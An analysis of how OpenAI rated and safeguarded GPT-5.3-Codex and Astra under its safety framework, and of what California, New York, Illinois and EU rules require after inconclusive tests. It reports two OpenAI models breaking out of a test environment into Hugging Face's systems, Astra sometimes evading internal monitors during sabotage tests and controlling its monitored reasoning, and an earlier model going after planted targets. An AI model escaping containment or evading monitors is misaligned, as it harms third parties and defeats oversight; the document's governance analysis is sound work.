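OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High activated "the associated safeguards", and it did not claim that its uncertainty justified weaker ones. But for large-scale internal use of High models, the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not prevent harm in the way an adequate set of internal safeguards would.

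OpenAI argued that it did not need such safeguards yet. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

OpenAI's reading has some support. Next to the list of safeguards, the framework describes the risk of a model escaping the company's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Sabotage is also less plausible from a model that loses track of its task after an hour than from one that can work for days. But the list itself does not include long-range autonomy as a condition.

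A passage in the framework's appendix counts more heavily against OpenAI. It lists lack of autonomy as one of the arguments a developer can use to satisfy the misalignment requirement, and suggests supporting it with tests showing that the model "cannot act autonomously". OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of autonomy and had relied on proxies. It also had some evidence that the model could act autonomously. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access to the model, saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI itself thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

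OpenAI therefore applied different standards of evidence to two abilities of the same model. It required safeguards for cyber skill because it could not rule out the danger, but for autonomy it waited for evidence that the ability was present, even though its autonomy tests were weaker than its cyber tests. On OpenAI's reading, even a confirmed High rating would not have required the missing safeguard, so the precautionary nature of the rating does not explain its absence. A company can still avoid much of the protection a precautionary rating is meant to bring if it adds a further condition for safeguards and requires proof that the condition is met.

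### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke California's SB 53, which obliges large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had triggered the High threshold but released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework requires at that level. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because its previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

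OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity after reading the documents. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

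The Midas Project has the better reading of the framework. OpenAI's reading is possible, but OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the same model that the clarification excused. Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question, which depends partly on how far a company may interpret its own promises after the fact.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy". Later and stronger models carried out the attack, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February. But OpenAI could no longer use its February argument for the models it was running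 in July.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI began some of the pauses before it had announced any concern about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided, workload by workload, what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including Astra. OpenAI's posts do not give the exact dates of this pause.

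On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios broke the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, in which a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

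OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs, evaluations and Astra work that already met the new requirements continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. If monitoring raised an alarm about a critical security boundary and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

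Fortune (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had determined Astra to be Critical, and described the pause as the company's first over safety. OpenAI's own post cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The difference matters because the framework calls for halting development when a model has reached Critical. Fortune also quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But according to OpenAI's later account, it paused training after the Hugging Face attack to harden its training systems, so the suspicion about Astra was at most part of the cause.

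On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was training future versions of Astra. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and explained why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, describes initial access as restricted to selected organisations. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has "broadly deployed". The limits were therefore partly temporary and partly about what the model would do for ordinary users.

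### The evidence OpenAI added in August

OpenAI had to find out whether Astra could discover new flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. While working on them, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

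Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped its protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra met the Critical threshold.

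These results are much stronger than the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra attacked real, well-defended software and found flaws that were not in any answer key. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and the published examples cover few systems. OpenAI may have had further evidence or relied on the alternative test, which is devising a new attack strategy from a general goal. Either way, it did not let the strict wording delay the rating.

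OpenAI had been less forthcoming in July. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already appeared to be Critical. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that the attack might not meet the requirement about all severity levels if it did not include the most serious flaws. OpenAI did not answer whether the models were Critical and said it was reviewing the incident. In its August post about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but it did not explain how the attack affected that assessment.

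That silence was a mistake even if the High rating was correct. An attack on a real company is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, so a developer that keeps its rating afterwards should explain which part of the threshold remains unmet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, demanded much the same of OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI slowed the development of Astra but did not stop it. Whether the framework required more depends on when the duty to halt began. If the duty began with the formal designation on 1 September, it had almost no effect, because when OpenAI announced the designation, it said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient. If the duty began when Astra gained the ability, it probably already applied in August, when OpenAI was still doing smaller training runs.

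The second reading would make the duty very hard to follow, since a developer cannot know the exact day a model crosses a threshold. The framework deals with this by requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it allowed work that met the stricter controls and paused the rest.

The duty to halt is also weaker than it sounds, because it lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard itself. The framework's example safeguards are for High models. In September, while the model was waiting for release, OpenAI said that Critical safeguards must cover misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model. It then judged its own measures sufficient to cover both.

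There is a case for working in this order. Safeguards written in 2025, before any such model existed, might have suited Astra badly, and OpenAI learned from the July attack how agents could get out of its test systems. Nothing in its posts suggests that it delayed the designation until the safeguards were ready, but a company that wanted to avoid a halt could do so by investigating a suspected danger until the release was prepared. The practical protection in August came from OpenAI's willingness to act on suspicion, which the framework left largely to its discretion.

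Astra's safeguards were much stronger than those on GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework required protection even for internal use because of Astra's cyber skill and ability to act autonomously. OpenAI required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and restricted them at first, then made them more widely available to staff as coding agents. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended automatic monitoring for unauthorised actions to outside customers.

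OpenAI reported on release day that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It also reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI regards the model's better behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. That design is reasonable, but it makes the release depend heavily on tests of how Astra behaves.

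### What a developer owes when new evidence follows a release

OpenAI soon qualified one of those test results. It had tested whether Astra would repeat the conduct behind the Hugging Face attack by giving it the hardest hacking tasks from that evaluation and planting tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The correction was welcome, but the caveat would have been more useful to customers and officials who read the zero result on 1 September if it had appeared alongside it.

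The framework gives developers relatively little guidance at this stage. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. It also promises to reassess its evaluations as elicitation methods improve. "Reasonable evidence" is a sensibly low bar, well short of proof. But the framework sets no deadline for the review and does not specify what finding would lead OpenAI to restrict or withdraw a model that people are already using.

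OpenAI had only just released GPT-5.6 Sol when the model took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a good argument for keeping it available, because the attack happened during testing with the production safeguards switched off, and later tests led the company to believe that those safeguards would have prevented it. But OpenAI ran those tests itself, and its September post cites no outside check of the result. A developer with evidence this serious about a model already in use should seek independent confirmation, and should limit the relevant functions more tightly until it arrives.

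Such limits are easier to impose on a model that runs on the developer's own computers than on one whose weights are public. The commentary on the framework makes this point about misuse, arguing that small-scale abuse would probably come to light before large-scale abuse and that the company could then withdraw the model. The argument is weaker for a model that acts without authorisation, because its first serious failure may be large. OpenAI also acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that limits on Astra's cyber functions will block some legitimate work by people trying to fix vulnerabilities.

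A fair rule would require no more evidence of danger to act after a release than before it, especially since many more people can use a released model. If new evidence would have made the developer hold the model back, the developer should restrict the dangerous function while it reassesses, then publish the outcome. It need not withdraw the whole product each time a test gives a worrying result.

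### The planned rewrite of the framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the company as already rewriting the document. OpenAI had also promised in February that a future version would state more explicitly what it meant about long-range autonomy.

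The rewrite was late by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it used the 2025 definition of the threshold and did not mention a new version. OpenAI therefore appears to have rated, safeguarded and released its first Critical model under a framework it had already decided to replace.

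## What American state laws and the EU AI Act require

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary documents, but a large developer can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. California's SB 53 made this change on 1 January 2026. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risk itself.

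None of the three state laws requires a developer to add safeguards once it knows, or should know, that a model is dangerous. Many of the duties they impose apply because a developer is large or is releasing a model, regardless of what its tests have shown. The duties that depend on knowledge mostly concern harm that has already happened.

### The duty to follow a published framework

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines the "frontier developers" it covers as those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting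 affiliated companies.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", applies safeguards based on its assessments, and reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other subjects include outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use.

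The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
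- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count.

"Foreseeable" normally refers to what a careful developer would anticipate, so SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes an element of constructive knowledge, meaning what a developer should have known. But SB 53 does not generally require developers to reduce foreseeable catastrophic risks. The definition only determines which risks fall under the law's provisions on developers' frameworks, their public statements and their employees' protected warnings.

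In California, a developer's own framework determines whether an inconclusive test obliges it to act. Amazon's framework promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" a dangerous ability, so a doubtful result creates no duty. Under the "cannot rule out" default that Anthropic used until February 2026, the same result would require safeguards. California would enforce both promises, so the company that made the more cautious one would run the greater legal risk.

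This gives developers a reason to promise less. The act doesn't forbid a developer to weaken its framework, and it requires no advance notice of changes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes for legal purposes, as Anthropic does. The duty to comply may then not cover promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

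Supporters of this approach can fairly answer that no legislature could have written good thresholds in 2025. OpenAI's evidence on cyberattacks changed a great deal between February and August 2026, and a fixed statutory test might have become outdated. Publication also opens a company to criticism if it retreats, as happened to Anthropic. These points justify letting companies choose their thresholds, but they are a weaker reason to let companies choose how sure they must be that a model is below one. A legislature could set a default for doubtful results without knowing anything about virology or software flaws.

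The ten subjects also leave out elicitation. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses its thresholds, but sets no standard for how hard the developer must try to bring out a model's abilities. A weak test would therefore satisfy the act unless the developer had committed to a stronger one in its framework.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's requirements. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats California's ten subjects and its definition of catastrophic risk. It requires slightly more detail, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject rather than how it "approaches" them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, uses California's wording, and its framework duty applies from 1 January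 2028.

### What a developer must report, and when

All three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same way. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
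- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the deception event can occur before anyone is harmed. A high score on a biological or cyber evaluation is not an incident under any of these laws, even if it proves that the model has a dangerous ability.

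California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The act does not define "discovering", which most naturally means actually knowing that an incident has happened. A developer that had the relevant facts but had not yet concluded that an incident had happened could argue that the 15 days had not started.

New York considered a similar loophole and closed it. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a deadline of 72 hours after a developer had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred.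 Under that wording, a company could have postponed its report by putting off the determination.

New York's amended RAISE Act kept the reasonable-belief trigger. Under the January 2026 bill, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same two triggers in the final law. Illinois adopted only the reasonable-belief wording.

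New York's amended act narrowed the definition of a safety incident. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the original act defined one as an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Some alarming test results might have met that definition. The amended act instead uses California's four events, so a developer may now have strong evidence of danger but no incident to report.

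The reasonable-belief trigger lies between actual and constructive knowledge. The deadline runs once a developer knows facts that would lead a reasonable developer to form the belief, even if it refuses to draw that conclusion itself. The wording does not cover facts that the developer never learned because it did not investigate, so a developer that runs few checks will have fewer facts that could support a reasonable belief.

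In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Because this duty applies only after an incident, it does not expressly require a developer to warn anyone if it concludes from tests that a model could soon kill people.

California can still learn about doubtful results through a routine report. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months, whatever the assessment found. The duty doesn't cover other risks, and the summaries are confidential. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

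| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers, from 1 January 2026 | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Report an incident | 15 days from "discovering" it | 72 hours from a "determination" or from facts supporting a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours from facts supporting a "reasonable belief" |
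| Warn of imminent death or serious injury from an incident | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery |
| Send summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

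The penalties in the last row apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because the definition of a large developer starts at $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter such a company more than the fine.

New York could extend its reporting rules without another statute. The amended act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services power to make rules and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could try to require developers to report results close to a capability threshold, though a developer might object that such a rule went beyond the incidents the legislature made reportable.

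### False assurances and employees' warnings

Of the rules in the state laws, the one on false statements comes closest to a "should have known" standard. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. All three acts exempt statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

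That exemption applies only if the developer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its statement. Suppose a developer barely tests a model, sincerely believes it is harmless and announces that it poses no catastrophic risk. If the announcement turns out to be materially false, the developer's sincerity would meet the good-faith condition, but a court would still have to decide whether it had reasonable grounds. A developer that had looked for almost no evidence would struggle to show them. A careless developer is therefore more exposed here than under the incident rules, where a developer that doesn't look may have nothing to report.

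The rule has less effect on a developer that admits its uncertainty. Anthropic's statement that it placed a model below a threshold "with some uncertainty" would be very hard to prove false. A large developer must still summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its report on a new model, including their results and how far outside evaluators took part. But it can release the model despite a worrying result if it discloses that result accurately and follows its framework.

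California and Illinois also protect employees who report danger, and they require less evidence for this than for any report by the company. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The protection applies even if no incident has occurred. An evaluator who reasonably believes that a release is dangerous may therefore inform the state attorney general even when the company has no duty to do so.

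The protection gives employees a right to speak but does not require anyone to act on what they report. A large developer must still investigate in some fashion, because it has to give any employee who uses its anonymous internal channel monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those whom the employee accuses, so directors would find it difficult to claim that they did not know about them.

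California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an Illinois improvement on California. California's law is stronger in one respect, because once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The new Illinois section has no matching rule, although it leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

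The analysis for the California Legislature also records that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. An outside tester who finds a danger may therefore lack the protection that a company's own evaluator has.

### What audits in Illinois will add

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Every year, the developer must hire an auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings.

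The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explain material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

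An audit could settle some disputes that outsiders now argue from system cards. If a framework required safeguards whenever tests could not rule out a danger, an auditor could check the underlying results to see whether the company had applied its own rule. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could also have examined how OpenAI arrived at its interpretation of the long-range autonomy condition, though the auditor would still have had to decide what an ambiguous promise meant.

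Auditors will mostly check whether a developer has met its duties under the act rather than whether its models are safe. Because the act lets the developer write the most important of those duties itself, a developer with a vague framework could pass every year while releasing models on doubtful evidence. Illinois also lets companies choose and pay their auditors. The ban on conditional payments removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

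### SB 1047 and the chance of federal pre-emption

California nearly enacted a duty that did depend on the danger itself. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model while such a risk existed. After an inconclusive test, the question would have been whether a reasonable developer would release the model on that evidence, whatever the developer's own framework contained.

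Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and the opening findings of SB 53 cite its recommendations. The findings also state that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. SB 53 is a transparency law and does not make that care a legal duty, as SB 1047 would have.

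The veto was defensible because there was no agreed standard of care for testing frontier models in 2024, and developers would have learned what "reasonable" meant only after a prosecution. But safety law often starts with a general duty that regulators and courts make more precise as they apply it. Companies have also since had to decide whether evidence was good enough anyway, under standards that each of them wrote and could change, which weakens the case against the duty.

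Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois.

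All three acts already include a milder form of federal priority. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. In California and New York, the federal document replaces only the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, it can replace the whole act, but only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

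### The European duty to assess and reduce risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

A provider, the act's term for a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including risks from the model's development, release and use. Because the risks need only be "possible", the duty applies even if the provider does not know or believe that its model is dangerous. The provider must first look for risks and then mitigate those that might exist. The act also defines systemic risk partly by its "reasonably foreseeable negative effects",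 so a risk can count even if the provider did not foresee it.

Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A developer therefore gains little from weak testing. If it learns nothing because it tested badly, it has broken the testing rule regardless of what it should have known. The state laws have no equivalent requirement.

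The article does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. A company that signs it agrees to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also explain how it uses these tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

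The signatory applies these criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may have failed to bring out an ability, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. Google DeepMind also leaves a gap below its critical levels, but mainly to allow for progress between assessments, so the signatory's margin has to cover more.

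A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the signatory must reduce the risk before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, and must then reassess the risk.

This is a version of the "cannot rule out" trigger, because a wide range of plausible results calls for a larger margin. The Code does not set the size of the margin or a level of confidence. Each signatory proposes its own criteria and must justify them in documents it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore challenge a careless judgement, which no outside body could do under the voluntary frameworks.

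Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

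A signatory must report harm if it has established, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused it. This standard resembles New York's reasonable belief, but the European duty covers more events. For example, a cyberattack that injures nobody can require a European report within five days but may not count as a critical safety incident under the American state laws.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard has more freedom over its method, but it still has every duty in Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

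The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider could therefore be fined for a failure it did not know about but should have avoided. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Commission has had only two months to investigate companies, hear their defences and decide on penalties, so it is not yet clear how much proof of safety it will expect.

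### One inconclusive result under each law

Suppose a large developer plans to release a new model next week and has chosen eight biological tests. The model scores below the developer's warning level on six and above it on one. The last test, a trial with novices, will take another month. Nobody has been harmed, and the model has not deceived anyone.

| Law | Must the developer delay or add safeguards? | Must it finish the trial first? | What must it publish or report? |
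|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if its framework requires this | Only if its framework requires this | A summary of its assessments and results at release, and no incident report |
| New York, from 2027 | Only if its framework requires this | Only if its framework requires this | The same as in California |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Only if its framework requires this | Only if its framework requires this | The same, plus a later audit report |
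| EU, for a signatory of the Code | Yes, unless the risk is acceptable after a safety margin | Not always, but it must justify its judgement without the result | Its assessment and reasons to the AI Office, and no incident report |
| EU, for other providers | It must mitigate possible systemic risks | Not expressly, but its testing must reflect the state of the art | Evidence that its own method of compliance is adequate |

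Under the state laws, what the developer must do depends on how its framework treats a single high score. If the framework refers such scores to an internal panel, as OpenAI's does, the developer would have to refer this one and could lawfully release the model if the panel was satisfied. If the framework required strong evidence that the ability was absent, the high score and the missing trial would probably oblige the developer to add safeguards. The state could penalise it for not adding them.

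The developer could truthfully publish that the model exceeded the warning level on one test and that a trial was still running. It would be in much greater legal danger if it announced that testing had ruled out serious biological risk, because the good-faith exemption would cover that claim only if it was also reasonable given the evidence available that week.

A signatory in Europe has a harder decision. It could release the model on time if its safeguards made the risk acceptable even under a pessimistic assumption about the trial, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Without them, it would need a convincing explanation of why the high score was misleading.

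If the trial ends a month after release and shows a large uplift, the state laws do not expressly require the developer to restrict the model. The developer must follow its own framework, but OpenAI's, for example, sets no deadline for reviewing new evidence. In the EU, the duty to assess and mitigate risks continues after release because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use. All three state acts leave duties under other laws in force, so a developer could comply with all three and still face a claim that releasing the model was negligent.

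## How consumer product, chemical and drug rules treat early warnings

Under the American state AI laws, a developer whose test proves that a model is dangerous does not have to report the result as an incident. The US Consumer Product Safety Act is stricter. Section 15(b) requires a company that sells a product such as a coffee maker to tell the government "immediately" about a suspected hazard, even if the hazard is unproven and nobody has been hurt.

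The duty covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers, who report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that enforces the act. A firm must report when it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must also report breaches of safety rules and of certain voluntary standards. The agency explains how it interprets this wording in part 1115 of its regulations, most of which dates from 1978 (CPSC, 2019).

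### What "reasonably supports the conclusion" requires

The CPSC expects a firm to report if a reasonable person "could conclude", given the information available, that its product creates an unreasonable risk. The firm would have to report even if another reasonable person might disagree about the same evidence. It does not need to find that the product is probably dangerous, but it must hold some information that points towards a hazard. A firm that has never examined its product may therefore have nothing to report, even though it cannot rule out a danger.

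When a firm suspects a defect, it asks whether the defect exists and then whether it could create a substantial risk of injury. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) urges firms to report if they are in doubt about either question. A pattern of failures, a large number of units sold or a severe possible injury can each be enough to make the risk substantial.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) lists complaints, test reports, expert reports, quality-control data, scientific studies and lawsuits as sources of evidence, and it tells firms not to wait for a serious injury or for certainty before reporting. It also makes early reporting less risky for firms. A firm can deny, in the report itself, that its information points to a reportable problem, and the CPSC does not routinely publish reports before its staff have made a preliminary finding about the hazard.

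### The investigation clock

Part 1115 turns "immediately" into a set of time limits, which leave out weekends and holidays.

1. The clock can start when information reaches an employee who can be expected to appreciate its significance. From then on, the CPSC treats the firm as having the information.
2. The information should ordinarily take no more than five days to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting.
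3. If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm can investigate for up to ten days. It can take longer only if it can show that a longer period is reasonable.
4. The firm must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion, even if its investigation is unfinished.

If the periods run consecutively, a firm has at most 16 working days, or a little over three weeks, though the regulation does not state that they do. A firm with clear evidence on the first day has only the 24 hours.

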